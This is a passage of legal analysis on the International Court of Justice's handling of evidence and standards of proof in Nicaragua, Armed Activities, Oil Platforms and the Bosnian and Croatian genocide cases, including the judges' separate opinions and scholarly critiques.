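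Schwebel also objected to how the Court had applied its rules. The United States had filed documents that it said Salvadoran government forces had captured from rebels. The Court would not rely on interpretations of the code names in them, such as the American claim that "Lagos" meant Nicaragua, without expert help. Schwebel replied that the documents came with glossaries and that Nicaragua's own pleadings explained the code. He argued that by discounting the documents, the Court had also lost the independent evidence that the press reports could have corroborated. El Salvador claimed to have "positive proof" of the arms traffic, but the Court never asked to see it.

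These are strong objections, particularly the last, because asking would have taken the Court little effort. But Schwebel admitted that the United States had made matters worse by staying away and that some of its public statements had been "less than candid".

Schwebel returned to the case 26 years later in *Celebrating a Fraud on the Court* (2012). He described an explosion at a car repair shop in Managua in May 1993 that exposed a weapons cache belonging to the Salvadoran rebels. The cache held surface-to-air missiles and some 300 passports, and investigators later found more caches elsewhere in the country. Schwebel took this as proof that d'Escoto's sworn denial had been false and that Nicaragua had deceived the Court.

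The discovery makes the denial much harder to believe, but it does not settle the question before the Court, because weapons found in 1993 do not show when they arrived or who in the government knew of them by 1986. One rebel faction accepted sole responsibility for the stores. Schwebel also overstated the Court's position when he wrote that it had "essentially accepted the truth" of the affidavit. The Court treated ministers' denials with reserve and found the opposing evidence insufficient, though it did say that its reasoning about the arms traffic gave it a further reason to take Nicaragua's word into account.

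### The method of Armed Activities

The Court set out its approach more briefly in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of aggression, human rights abuses and plunder during the war that began in 1998. Uganda replied that its troops had been there with the Congolese government's consent until 11 September 1998, when Uganda decided to act in self-defence.

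In paragraph 61 of the Armed Activities judgment, the Court wrote that it would be cautious about material "specially prepared for this case" and material from a single source. It preferred evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge of them. As in Nicaragua, it gave particular attention to admissions against a state's interest. It also gave weight to evidence whose accuracy no impartial person had challenged, even before the litigation.

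In this paragraph, the Court singles out evidence from people directly involved in the events whom experienced judges had later cross-examined. It had in mind the Porter Commission, a judicial inquiry led by Justice David Porter. Uganda's government had set up the inquiry in 2001 to investigate allegations by UN experts that Ugandans were plundering the Congo's natural resources. The commission's report deserved special weight because the commissioners had questioned soldiers and officials, and because both states accepted the report. Uganda could also hardly dismiss damaging findings as propaganda from its opponent, since it had created the inquiry itself.

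The Commission's hearings helped the Congo prove that Uganda had captured towns in the east. General James Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces, told the commissioners about fighting at Beni on 7 August 1998. The Court used such testimony, along with other Ugandan statements and maps from the parties, to work out which places Uganda had taken and when. The dates mattered because the Court held that the Congo had withdrawn any consent by 8 August at the latest. Uganda captured Bunia and Watsa later that month, after the consent had ended but before the period for which it claimed self-defence.

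The Congo failed to prove that Ugandan troops had also joined an airborne attack on Kitona, a military base in the far west of the country, on 4 August 1998. Neither side disputed that Uganda was fighting in the Congo that month, which made the allegation plausible. But the Congo relied heavily on press reports, second-hand accounts and statements gathered by its own authorities. It had nothing comparable to Kazini's testimony, and the Court held that Uganda's participation had not been established to its satisfaction.

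The Court found ample evidence that Ugandan soldiers and officers, including the most senior, had looted gold, diamonds and other natural resources, and it held Uganda responsible. But it found no credible evidence that the government had a policy of plunder. The Porter Commission had come to much the same view. Its findings against Uganda's own officers were admissions against interest, which made them more reliable than its finding in favour of the government that had appointed it.

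The Court found that Uganda's military activities between August 1998 and June 2003 had violated the ban on aggressive force as well as human rights and humanitarian law (McGuinness, 2006, *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*). It set the compensation in 2022.

### The working order

In the two judgments, the Court appears to ask five questions about a piece of evidence before considering whether the evidence as a whole is enough. The order below is a reconstruction, since the Court has never published such a list and does not always ask all five.

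| Question | Worth more | Worth less |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it come from? | An official record with the exact words | A newspaper quotation, a translation or an unnamed source |
| How close was the source to the event? | Someone who took part or saw it, speaking at the time | Hearsay, or an opinion about what probably happened |
| What did the source stand to gain? | A disinterested witness, or an official who damages his own state | A minister defending his government, or material produced for the case |
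| Does anything independent support it? | Separate sources that agree | A single source, however often others repeat it |
| Has anyone tested it? | Cross-examination by experienced judges | A written statement whose author nobody has questioned |

The Court can accept weak evidence when other evidence corroborates it. It admitted that it lacked full proof of arms shipments through Nicaragua before 1981, but inferred them from "a number of concordant indications". In Armed Activities, it similarly used UN reports on the Congo, seeking support from other credible sources where necessary. UN reports mattered again in The Gambia's case against Myanmar.

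### Where the method breaks down

The method depends on knowing where information originally came from. If ten newspapers publish the same story, they may have ten informants or one, and journalists who protect their sources will not reveal which. Official reports can have the same problem when a UN body relies on a charity that relied on a local radio station. The Court warned about this in the Nicaragua case but used press reports citing unnamed American officials to help identify who laid the mines. It did not say how many officials there were or whether they spoke independently.

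The answers to these questions can also conflict. Kazini had direct knowledge and faced skilled questioning, but he testified about three years after the capture of Beni. A soldier's diary from August 1998 would have been closer to the event but untested by cross-examination. The Court has not said which kind of evidence it would prefer if the two differed.

Deciding what counts as an admission can be just as hard. In a 1985 interview, Ortega offered to stop the movement of military aid "through Nicaragua to El Salvador". This could mean that his government was sending arms, or only that it would try harder to catch smugglers. The Court declined to treat it as an admission because Nicaragua had firmly denied the traffic before and after the interview. Yet a guilty government would have issued the same denials, and the Court gave such denials little weight elsewhere in the judgment.

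## Suggestive but not conclusive evidence: Oil Platforms

In *Nicaragua* and *Armed Activities*, much of the best evidence came from admissions. In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), Iran admitted very little when the United States accused it of attacking two ships in the Persian Gulf, so the United States had to rely on photographs, missile fragments and the serial numbers on mines. The International Court of Justice held that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either attack.

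Iran and Iraq were at war from 1980 to 1988. In 1984 Iraq began attacking tankers that carried Iranian oil, and in the "Tanker War" that followed, missiles and mines hit ships of various nationalities. Both sides laid mines. Kuwait believed that Iran was targeting its ships and asked for foreign protection. In response, the United States put 11 Kuwaiti ships under the US flag and sent warships to escort them.

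On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near Kuwait's harbour and injured six of the crew. Three days later American destroyers attacked two Iranian oil platforms in the Reshadat complex. On 14 April 1988 a mine near Bahrain damaged an American warship, the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, and injured ten sailors. Four days later American forces attacked two more oil complexes, Salman and Nasr, in a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates.

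### Why the United States had to prove an Iranian attack

Iran sued the United States in 1992 under a 1955 treaty that guaranteed freedom of commerce between their territories. The United States admitted attacking the platforms but relied on an exception in the treaty for measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". The Court held that this exception could justify armed force only if the force was lawful self-defence.

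A state may use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack, a term the Court reserves for the gravest uses of force. Because the United States pleaded self-defence, it had to prove that Iran had committed such an attack, that its own response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets.

Iran suggested that Iraq had caused both incidents to draw other countries into the war. The Court did not have to decide which country was responsible. If the judges thought Iran and Iraq equally likely to have fired the missile, the United States lost, because evidence that leaves a fact as likely to be false as true does not prove it. Iran could win without proving its theory about Iraq, as long as the American evidence did not rule that theory out.

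It is less clear how the Court would have ruled if the judges had thought Iran somewhat more likely than Iraq to be responsible for the missile, say by 60 per cent to 40. That would have been enough to prove Iran's responsibility on the balance of probabilities. The Court wrote that it did not have to attribute the missile to either country "on the basis of a balance of evidence". It may have meant simply that it did not have to choose between two suspects, or that a slightly stronger case against Iran would not be enough.

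### The missile that hit the Sea Isle City

The United States argued that the missile was an HY-2, a Chinese-made anti-ship missile known as the Silkworm. It said the missile came from the direction of the Fao peninsula, part of which Iran had captured from Iraq in 1986, and that Iran had working launchers there. It supported these claims with technical evidence and a witness, and added more general evidence that Iran was to blame.

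| Evidence | What it supported | The gap the Court found |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images of four alleged missile sites, with an expert report | Iran had launchers in the Fao area | The images were not clear enough, even with the help of both sides' experts |
| Fragments of missiles from similar attacks in early 1987 | The missile was a Silkworm launched from land | The United States had no fragments of the missile that hit this ship |
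| A Kuwaiti officer's statement that he saw the missile pass overhead | It came from the direction of Fao | He made the statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact |
| A threat by Iran's President, Ali Khamenei, some three months earlier, to attack the United States if it did not "leave the region" | Iran intended to attack American targets | A threat does not show who carried out a later attack |
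| Lloyd's Maritime Information Service, *Jane's Intelligence Review* and other public sources that blamed Iran | Informed observers held Iran responsible | The Court did not know where they had got their information |

The officer's statement had another problem. He had signed it in English and in Arabic, but only the English text gave the missile's direction of travel, the detail that linked the missile to Fao.

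Even reliable evidence of the missile's course over Kuwait might not have shown where it came from, because Iran argued that a Silkworm could follow a curved or bent path. The two sides also disagreed about its range. The alleged launch site was more than 100 km away, and Iran said that a standard Silkworm could fly at most 95 km, while the United States said about 105 km. The Court did not decide who was right because different models existed and no one could show which had hit the ship. It called the evidence from other missiles "suggestive, but no more".

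The United States also tried to rule out Iraq. Its images showed no Iraqi launchers in the Fao area, and its radar planes had detected no Iraqi military aircraft over the northern Gulf. The Court did not discuss these points in its findings. The images were weak evidence because they were too unclear to show that Iran had launchers, so they were probably also too unclear to rule out Iraqi ones.

The reports of earlier launches might have been the most useful evidence for the United States. Two Kuwaiti officers stated that soldiers on Kuwaiti islands had seen six missiles leave Iranian-held territory in 1987. These sightings would have contradicted Iran's claim that the launch sites it had captured were out of action. But the officers were mostly reporting what others had seen, and the Court wrote that it could not rely on the witness evidence.

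Proof that Iran had fired the missile would not have been enough to establish an armed attack on the United States. The Court reasoned that, from that distance, the missile could not have been aimed at a particular ship, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. The United States also cited earlier incidents, including the mining of the American-flagged tanker *Bridgeton*, but the Court found no proof that anyone had laid that mine to harm American ships in particular. It held that even if Iran was responsible for all these incidents, together they did not amount to an armed attack on the United States.

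### The mine that struck the Samuel B. Roberts

The evidence about the mine was stronger. In the days after the explosion, Belgian, Dutch and American forces found several moored mines nearby. Their serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines, including those American forces had found months earlier aboard the Iranian ship *Iran Ajr*.

The United States said it had caught the *Iran Ajr* laying mines in international waters about 50 nautical miles north-east of Bahrain. Iran admitted that the ship was carrying mines but said it was only transporting them to a different area. Iran also claimed to have laid mines solely for defence, in the Khor Abdullah Channel. The Court acknowledged evidence that Iran's minelaying was not limited to this. The United States also cited statements by Iranian military leaders and the conclusions of the shipping industry as evidence that Iran regularly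 used mines against neutral ships.

The serial numbers were evidence that the mines found near the *Roberts* were Iranian and that Iran had mines from the same stock at sea. But the numbers came from neighbouring mines, not from the one that exploded. The Court called the matching serial numbers "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Its only explicit reason for doubt was that Iraq was also laying mines, so Iran's other minelaying did not prove that Iran had laid this one.

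The Court did not explain how an Iraqi mine could have ended up among Iranian ones. Iraq could have mined the same shipping lane by coincidence, or a mine could have drifted there from elsewhere. Both are possible, but each requires more explanation than the theory that the *Roberts* hit one of several Iranian mines in the area. The Court cited no specific evidence that Iraq had laid mines near where the ship was damaged.

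### What "not conclusive" meant

In ordinary English, "highly suggestive" evidence makes a conclusion more likely than not. If the Court used the phrase that way, the United States had proved its point on the balance of probabilities, and the Court must have required more. It did not say how much more. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court used the word "conclusive" while requiring that the evidence leave no reasonable doubt. The word could mean the same in *Oil Platforms*, or something less strict, such as clear and convincing evidence.

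The Court did not explain why it left this open. It may have seen no need to be precise, because it held that the American attacks would have been unlawful even if Iran was guilty. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying but, as far as the evidence showed, never about military activity on the platforms. This suggested it had not thought the attacks necessary. American forces had also hit one of the Reshadat platforms only as a "target of opportunity". The Court considered the April 1988 operation, which destroyed two frigates, a disproportionate response to a mine that had damaged one ship and killed nobody.

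The judges decided by fourteen votes to two that the treaty's security exception did not justify the attacks. Iran still received no compensation, because the attacks had not interfered with commerce between the two territories. The Reshadat platforms were under repair when the United States attacked them, and it had banned imports from Iran by the time of the later attacks. In *The World Court Finds that U.S. Attacks on Iranian Oil Platforms*, Bekker (2003) summarised the result as an unlawful use of force that did not violate the treaty.

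### Higgins and Buergenthal on the Court's method

Several judges thought the Court should not have ruled on self-defence once it had found no breach of the treaty. Some of them also criticised its treatment of the evidence. Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, objected that the Court had told the United States it bore the burden of proof and had called the evidence "insufficient" without saying what standard it had to meet.

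In her view, the Court's main aim in earlier cases was to keep its freedom in evaluating evidence. She pointed out that other international bodies, such as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, had discussed their standards in detail. Even if the Court did not want to set a general standard, she argued, it should have stated one for this case. She also asked what the Court meant by noting that there was "no direct evidence" of the type of missile. It might have been rejecting all indirect evidence, despite having accepted such evidence in *Corfu Channel*, or saying that this particular evidence left too much doubt.

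Higgins thought the Court had treated the two incidents unevenly, examining the confused evidence about the missile over 15 paragraphs but assessing the evidence about the mine, which she called "on any test rather weighty", in one. She took no position on whether the Court's conclusions about the facts were right. Her count slightly exaggerates the difference, since only ten paragraphs deal directly with the missile and two others set out the parties' arguments about the mine. But the Court did spend much longer explaining the easier of the two findings.

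Buergenthal (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal*, noted that the Court had asked for "sufficient" evidence about the missile but "conclusive" evidence about the mine. He wondered why "highly suggestive" evidence was not sufficient. He also objected that the Court had examined the evidence about the missile piece by piece. Even if no single item proved that Iran had fired it, he argued, the items together might show that the United States had reasonable grounds to think so.

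This objection applies better to some of the evidence than to the rest. The missile's type, its direction and the existence of Iranian launchers were successive steps in one argument, which each uncertain step weakened. If each of the three were 80 per cent certain and independent of the others, the chance that all three were true would be about 51 per cent. By contrast, Khamenei's threat and the reported earlier launches each made Iran a more likely culprit whether or not the other evidence was sound. The Court dismissed the threat because it did not prove who had carried out the attack. Buergenthal replied that it was still relevant to Iran's intentions.

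He also thought the public sources deserved more weight, since sailors in the Gulf relied on them. In his view, these sources might have been enough to require Iran to show they were unreliable. The sources' reputation did not show where their reports came from, but the Court could have asked about this.

Buergenthal was partly applying a different legal test from the majority, which asked whether Iran had actually attacked. He interpreted the treaty as requiring that the United States had reasonably believed its measures were necessary, which it could have done even if it was wrong about who fired the missile. A government that acts within days on incomplete intelligence can meet Buergenthal's test much more easily.

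### Owada on unequal access to proof

Owada (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Owada*, agreed that the United States had failed to prove its case, but thought the two sides had faced very different tasks. Iran did not have to prove that the Americans had attacked its platforms, because the attacks were public knowledge and the United States did not deny them. The United States had to prove that Iran was behind attacks that Iran denied. If it failed, it lost its claim against Iran and could also be held responsible for attacking the platforms in response.

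Owada added that the case had a "hidden third party", Iraq. It had been fighting in the same waters and was the other obvious suspect, but it took no part in the proceedings. He accepted that the Court could do little about this imbalance. He wanted the judges to investigate more actively, if necessary on their own initiative, but did not propose moving the burden of proof to Iran. He also quoted an earlier judge, Hersch Lauterpacht, who had warned against requiring "unduly exacting" proof.

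Owada saw some value in *Corfu Channel*'s rule that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when its opponent controls the territory. But he saw an important difference in the Gulf, where he understood the incidents to have happened in international waters that Iran did not control. This is true of the mine but only partly true of the missile. The ship was in Kuwaiti waters, but the alleged launch sites were on land that Iran held at the time. The United States could photograph those sites but not inspect them, a problem much like Britain's on the Albanian coast.

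The inference in *Corfu Channel* was easier to draw because Britain only had to prove that Albania knew of the mines, not who had laid them, and the Court's experts could check what could be seen from the coast. The United States had to identify the attacker in a sea where two countries were laying mines. The American case was closer to Britain's failed claim that Yugoslavia had laid the mines. But the Court was also more demanding in 2003. In 1949 it had accepted that the British ships struck mines from the minefield found nearby, because the alternative was too great a coincidence. In *Oil Platforms* it did not ask how great a coincidence it would have been for the *Roberts* to strike an Iraqi mine so close to several Iranian ones.

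### Should self-defence have one standard?

Green argues in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* that the Court should announce a single standard for proving that an armed attack took place and who committed it. Apart from action by the United Nations, self-defence is the only clearly recognised legal justification for using military force. Governments also judge for themselves, at least at first, whether they have been attacked, and some claim it dishonestly. If the Court announced a standard, governments would know what evidence they might later have to produce.

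Green favours a standard of clear and convincing evidence. He argues that a balance of probabilities would be too low for a finding that permits a state to go to war, while proof beyond reasonable doubt would be unrealistic for a state that has to defend itself quickly. The United States has often claimed to have "compelling" or "convincing" evidence when it used force, for example against Libya in 1986 and Iraq in 1993. Green takes this to suggest that the standard may already fit what states do, though he admits that one country's practice does not make law.

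He also thinks the Court was already moving towards this standard in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*. In his reading, the Court's rejection of "highly suggestive" evidence about the mine shows that it wanted more than a balance of probabilities, while its assessment of the evidence shows that it clearly did not demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. The first point is persuasive, but the second is harder to accept because the Court never said how much doubt about the mine it would have accepted.

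Defenders of the Court's silence on the standard of proof usually argue that its disputes vary too much for a fixed standard. *Nicaragua* involved thousands of events in a long conflict, while *Oil Platforms* centred on two incidents at sea. Green accepts a flexible standard for international law as a whole, including higher standards for graver charges. He rejects it for armed attacks because the legal question is always whether a use of force was among the gravest, however large the surrounding conflict.

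This is a good answer to the argument about scale, but cases also differ in how much evidence a state can obtain. A country that recovers an unexploded missile on its own soil can prove more than one that has to identify a missile from a witness's memory. The Court could keep a fixed standard and still allow for this difference by letting the disadvantaged state rely more on inference, as it did in *Corfu Channel*.

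Green's strongest complaint is that the Court used different standards for the same kind of question in *Armed Activities*. In his view, it required clear and convincing evidence of attacks in the eastern Congo but apparently only a balance of probabilities for the raid on Kitona. He calls this arbitrary, though not biased, since the changes did not consistently favour either side. But he infers the lower standard for Kitona largely from the absence of stricter language. If Farnelli is right that the Court often uses different words for the same standard, some of these changes may be only in wording.

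If the Court had named a standard of proof, the judges would have had to explain what the evidence about the mine lacked. The United States would then have known whether it had failed to show that Iran's responsibility was highly probable or had only failed to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges who agreed to require "clear and convincing" evidence could still have disagreed about whether the matching serial numbers met that standard.

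## The highest standard: the Bosnian and Croatian genocide cases

Just over three years after *Oil Platforms*, the Court finally stated how strong the evidence before it had to be. The case was *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called *Bosnia v. Serbia*, in which Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide during the Bosnian war of the 1990s. Croatia's suit against Serbia over the fighting in Croatia had the same official title, and the Court decided it in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015). Both wars began as Yugoslavia broke up and Serb leaders tried to unite the Serb areas of Croatia and Bosnia with Serbia.

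The Genocide Convention lists five kinds of act, such as killing members of a group or causing them serious bodily or mental harm. These acts are genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A soldier who murders civilians because of their religion does not commit genocide unless he means to destroy their religious group, in whole or in part. Under the Court's narrow reading of this requirement, the targeted part of the group must be substantial, and the intended destruction must be physical or biological, so an attack on a group's culture is not enough.

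Graves and survivors' testimony can prove killings, but few governments write down that they intend to destroy a people. Judges usually have to infer that intent from what the killers did, which may also be consistent with another aim, such as driving the survivors away.

### The standard set in 2007

Bosnia argued that the balance of probabilities should apply because the case concerned a breach of treaty rather than a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left "no room for reasonable doubt". The Court adopted neither formula. In paragraph 209 it held that charges of exceptional gravity against a state require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and that it must be "fully convinced" that genocide has been clearly established. It applied the same standard to proof that the acts were attributable to Serbia.

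Bosnia also accused Serbia of failing to prevent genocide and to punish those responsible. For these claims, the Court required proof at "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" (para. 210). It did not explain how this standard differs from being fully convinced.

The Court wrote that it had "long recognized" the rule for grave charges, but cited only *Corfu Channel*. In that case, it had not specified the degree of certainty such a charge needs, and the word "fully" was new.

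### Why Srebrenica was different

For years, Serb forces in many places killed, tortured, raped and expelled Muslims, often by similar methods. Bosnia argued that this pattern "speaks for itself", but in paragraph 373 the Court rejected the argument as too broad. An applicant can prove genocidal intent by convincingly demonstrating a general plan to destroy the group. Otherwise it must prove intent from particular circumstances, and a pattern of conduct is enough only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent".

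The closest thing to a plan was six strategic goals that the Bosnian Serb assembly's president issued in May 1992, which included separation from the other two communities, new borders and an outlet to the sea. The Court accepted that Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, shared these goals with Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader. But the Bosnian Serbs could achieve the goals by expelling people. Even in Bosnia's translation of a 1994 speech, which Serbia disputed, Karadžić spoke of driving Muslims and Croats from their homes, not of destroying them.

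The Court accepted that atrocities had happened. For example, it called the evidence of serious physical abuse at the Omarska camp "abundant and persuasive". But it found that Bosnia had proved an intent to destroy the group only at Srebrenica.

Srebrenica was a UN "safe area" in eastern Bosnia that held about 40,000 Muslims, many of them refugees. Even there, the Court found that the evidence from before July 1995 was consistent with an aim of expelling the inhabitants. In March 1995, Karadžić had ordered operations to create "an unbearable situation of total insecurity", with no hope of survival for the inhabitants. Bosnia's counsel argued that there could be no clearer definition of genocidal intent. The Court replied that expelling the inhabitants would have achieved the purpose of the operation. The objective in an order of 2 July was only to reduce the enclave to its urban area.

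Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica on 11 July 1995. Starting the next day, they separated the men and older boys from their families and put the women, children and elderly on buses to Bosnian-held territory. They killed more than 7,000 of the men and boys. A plan to expel the population does not explain the killings, because the soldiers could have put the men on the buses too. A wish to weaken the enemy army does not explain them well either, since the killers made no effort to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

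The Court relied here on the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN had set up to try individuals. The tribunal's judges had inferred a plan from the number and type of units involved, their coded language, the scale of the executions and the unvarying method. They had also reasoned that the Muslims of Srebrenica would inevitably disappear as a community, because about a fifth of its members were dead and everyone else was gone, including the women and children removed in bus convoys. This forced removal therefore supported the inference of genocide, whereas elsewhere in Bosnia forced removal had been the alternative explanation.

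The Court agreed that this was genocide, and that Bosnia had not proved that the intent to destroy existed before about 12 or 13 July. It also agreed that the Muslims of Srebrenica were a substantial part of the group. They were a small percentage of Bosnia's Muslims, but the tribunal had found that their importance went beyond their number.

### How far the Court relied on the tribunal

The ICJ has no investigators comparable to the ICTY's, who had spent more than a decade gathering documents and questioning witnesses. Before using their work, the Court considered how much weight to give the material from each stage of a criminal case.

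| Stage before the tribunal | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor charges genocide | None | It is one party's allegation |
| The prosecutor leaves out or drops a genocide charge | May be significant | The Court gave no detailed reason in 2007 |
| Judges confirm the charges or issue an arrest warrant | None | They look only for a prima facie case or reasonable grounds |
| Judges refuse to acquit halfway through the trial | None | They ask only whether the evidence could support a conviction |
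| Trial judges make findings of fact | "Highly persuasive", unless overturned on appeal | Both sides have tested the evidence, and guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Trial judges draw conclusions from those facts, for example about intent | "Due weight" | The same |
| Judges sentence someone who has pleaded guilty | "A certain weight" | They must check that the plea has a factual basis |

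The trial of Momčilo Krajišnik, the assembly president who had issued the strategic goals, shows why the stage of the proceedings matters. In August 2005 the judges refused to dismiss the genocide charges against him, but a year later they acquitted him of genocide because the prosecution had not proved specific intent.

By 2007 the tribunal had convicted people of genocide-related crimes only over Srebrenica. The Court counted this against Bosnia's wider claim, and listed the acquittals and the cases in which the prosecutor had withdrawn genocide charges or never brought them. These outcomes are weaker evidence than the tribunal's positive findings. An acquittal means only that the prosecutor did not prove the case against one person. The prosecutor withdrew the genocide charges against Biljana Plavšić, a Bosnian Serb leader, as part of a plea agreement, so the withdrawal may reflect the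 agreement more than the facts.

Croatia later challenged the rule on missing charges, arguing that a prosecutor may leave out a charge for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 2015 the Court kept the rule but said that an absence of charges was not decisive. It pointed out that the tribunal had charged very senior leaders over the war in Croatia, and that the prosecutor had accused Milošević of genocide in Bosnia but not in Croatia. That comparison makes the omission more significant, because the same office had considered Milošević's role in both wars.

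The Court deferred to the tribunal on what had happened in the wars and on criminal liability, but not on the general rules that decide when a state is responsible for what others do.

### Why Serbia was not held to have committed genocide

The killers at Srebrenica belonged mainly to the army of Republika Srpska, the state that the Bosnian Serbs had declared. Bosnia had to prove that Serbia was legally responsible for their acts. Serbia paid some of the army's officers and had handled the paperwork for the promotion of its commander, General Ratko Mladić. The Court held that this did not make the officers Serbian officials, since they served Republika Srpska and, as far as the evidence showed, took their orders from it.

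A state is also responsible for a force so completely dependent on it that the force is merely the state's instrument. The Court accepted that Republika Srpska could not have carried out its most important military operations without Serbian support. But the leaders of the two sides had disagreed about strategy, which was evidence that the Bosnian Serbs had some real independence.

Bosnia's other option was to prove that Serbia had ordered the massacre or had "effective control" of the operation, a test from *Nicaragua*. Bosnia preferred the ICTY's looser test of "overall control", which the tribunal had applied to Serbia's relationship with the Bosnian Serbs in *Tadić*, an earlier trial. The Court rejected that test for state responsibility because it stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

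In 2002, a Dutch research institute and the CIA each reported finding no evidence that Belgrade had taken part in the executions, but the Dutch researchers concluded that Belgrade had known of the planned attack on the enclave. Bosnia suspected that the parts of the Serbian defence council's records that Serbia had blacked out would reveal more. The Court found, on the evidence it had, that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Serbia.

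Bosnia also relied on a 2005 declaration in which the government of Serbia and Montenegro condemned the killings and blamed "an undemocratic regime of terror and death". The Court called this a political statement that the government had not intended as an admission. The Court had been more willing to find an admission in *Nicaragua*, but this declaration expressly denied that the killers had represented Serbia or Montenegro, so it was a poor basis for attributing the massacre to the state.

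Complicity was a closer question, because Serbia's general support had provided at least part of the resources that the killers used. But Serbia was an accomplice only if it kept helping them while knowing that they intended to destroy the group. The main staff made its decision shortly before the killings, most of which took place between 13 and 16 July. The Court held that nobody had conclusively shown that Belgrade learned of the decision in time.

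| Question in 2007 | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Court have jurisdiction? | Yes | 10–5 |
| Did Serbia commit genocide? | No | 13–2 |
| Did it conspire to commit genocide or incite it? | No | 13–2 |
| Was it complicit in genocide? | No | 11–4 |
| Did it fail in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica? | Yes | 12–3 |
| Did it break the Convention by not handing Mladić to the tribunal? | Yes | 14–1 |
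| Did it disobey the Court's provisional measures of 1993? | Yes | 13–2 |
| Was the declaration that it had breached its duty to prevent enough, without compensation? | Yes | 13–2 |

Serbia owed no compensation for failing to prevent the genocide because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian pressure would have stopped it.

### Croatia's attempt to soften the test

Croatia asked the Court to reconsider paragraph 373, which it called excessively restrictive. Taken literally, the requirement that a pattern "could only point to" genocide means ruling out every other possibility, however far-fetched. Croatia proposed the wording of the ICTY's 2012 judgment in *Tolimir*, which allowed judges to infer genocidal intent from all the evidence together if this was the only *reasonable* inference. Serbia replied that the two tests were equally strict.

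The Court adopted Croatia's wording but accepted Serbia's argument. In paragraph 148 it held that reasonableness had been implicit in the 2007 test. A pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent if and only if that is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from it. The Court added that any other reading would make inference impossible. Intent must therefore be the only rational conclusion but need not be the only possible one, which settled an old argument from *Corfu Channel*. The Court was to clarify the test again in the case against Myanmar.

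In the 2015 case, Croatia and Serbia disagreed less about what had happened than about why. Serbia acknowledged that various armed groups had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity against Croats. The Court rejected some of Croatia's evidence, including police records of interviews that the witnesses had not signed and that seemed to be in the officers' own words, but it was still fully convinced that the Yugoslav army and Serb forces had killed and seriously harmed many Croats.

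The Court also found a pattern in which the forces would shell and occupy a town or village, create a climate of fear through killings and other abuse, and finally expel the Croats. Croatia listed 17 factors that it said revealed genocidal intent, from the scale of the attacks to the destruction of churches. According to *Separate opinion of Judge Keith*, Croatia had claimed in its first written pleading that each factor on its original list was sufficient by itself. The Court considered five the most important, mainly those about the scale of the attacks, the targeting of Croats and the harm done to them.

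### How another aim defeated the claim

In the trial of Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, the ICTY had already found beyond reasonable doubt that the common purpose of the attacks was to create an ethnically Serb territory by displacing Croats and other non-Serbs. The Court agreed, and saw the killings as a means of making people flee, an aim that did not require their physical destruction.

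Other evidence was consistent with displacement. Between 80,000 and 100,000 people fled one Serb-held region in a year. After the siege of Vukovar, a city in eastern Croatia, Serb forces evacuated many civilians and held some captured fighters as prisoners of war. They murdered others at nearby Ovčara, but the tribunal had concluded that the killers there wanted to punish enemy soldiers. It had also found that the attackers were punishing the city as an example to others. Such explanations can defeat a charge of genocide even when they point to other crimes.

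The Court also compared the number of victims with the size of the group. Croatia put the dead at 12,500, which Serbia disputed. Even that figure was only about 0.7 per cent of the 1.7 to 1.8 million Croats living in the regions concerned, whereas the share at Srebrenica was roughly a fifth. These percentages depend partly on how broadly the targeted part of the group is defined. Croatia had chosen a very large part, which made it easy to prove that the part was substantial but hard to show that anyone had tried to destroy it.

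Two pieces of evidence pointed more directly to genocide. In a 1991 report, a Yugoslav army security officer wrote that the troops of the paramilitary leader known as Arkan were committing "uncontrolled genocide" around Vukovar. The Court gave this little weight because the report contained no examples and no reasons for using the word. It also saw a video in which Arkan told his men to avoid killing Serbs in basements and to fire rockets at the floor above, where the Croats were. The judges found it hard to infer anything from an isolated incident in a long siege.

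The Court's treatment of the 17 factors is the weakest part of its reasoning. After discussing context, opportunity and Arkan, it dismissed the whole list in one sentence. Judge Buergenthal had complained in *Oil Platforms* that judges who examine evidence piece by piece may miss what it proves together, and Croatia could have made the same complaint. Weighing the factors together would probably not have changed the result, because most of them, including the looting, the destruction of churches and the expulsions themselves, fit a campaign of displacement at least as well as genocide.

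Croatia lost by 15 votes to 2, and one of the dissenters was Budislav Vukas, the judge it had appointed, as the Serbian website Peščanik reported. The Court unanimously rejected Serbia's counterclaim about Operation Storm, the 1995 offensive in which Croatia recaptured the Krajina region and most of the region's Serbs fled (van den Herik, 2015, *Introductory Note to Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*). It found that Croatian forces had killed Serbs who were fleeing or had stayed behind, but not on a scale that could only reasonably point to genocide.

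In deciding the counterclaim, the Court followed the ICTY's appeal judges, who had controversially overturned a finding that Croatia shelled Serb towns indiscriminately. The Court said it would depart from the tribunal on such an issue only in exceptional circumstances.

### Certainty, inference and the definition of genocide

Critics of these judgments often combine three separate requirements when they blame the outcome on a high standard of proof. First, the judges must be fully convinced. Second, a pattern of conduct proves intent only if no other reasonable inference explains it. Third, the intent must be to destroy a substantial part of the group physically or biologically.

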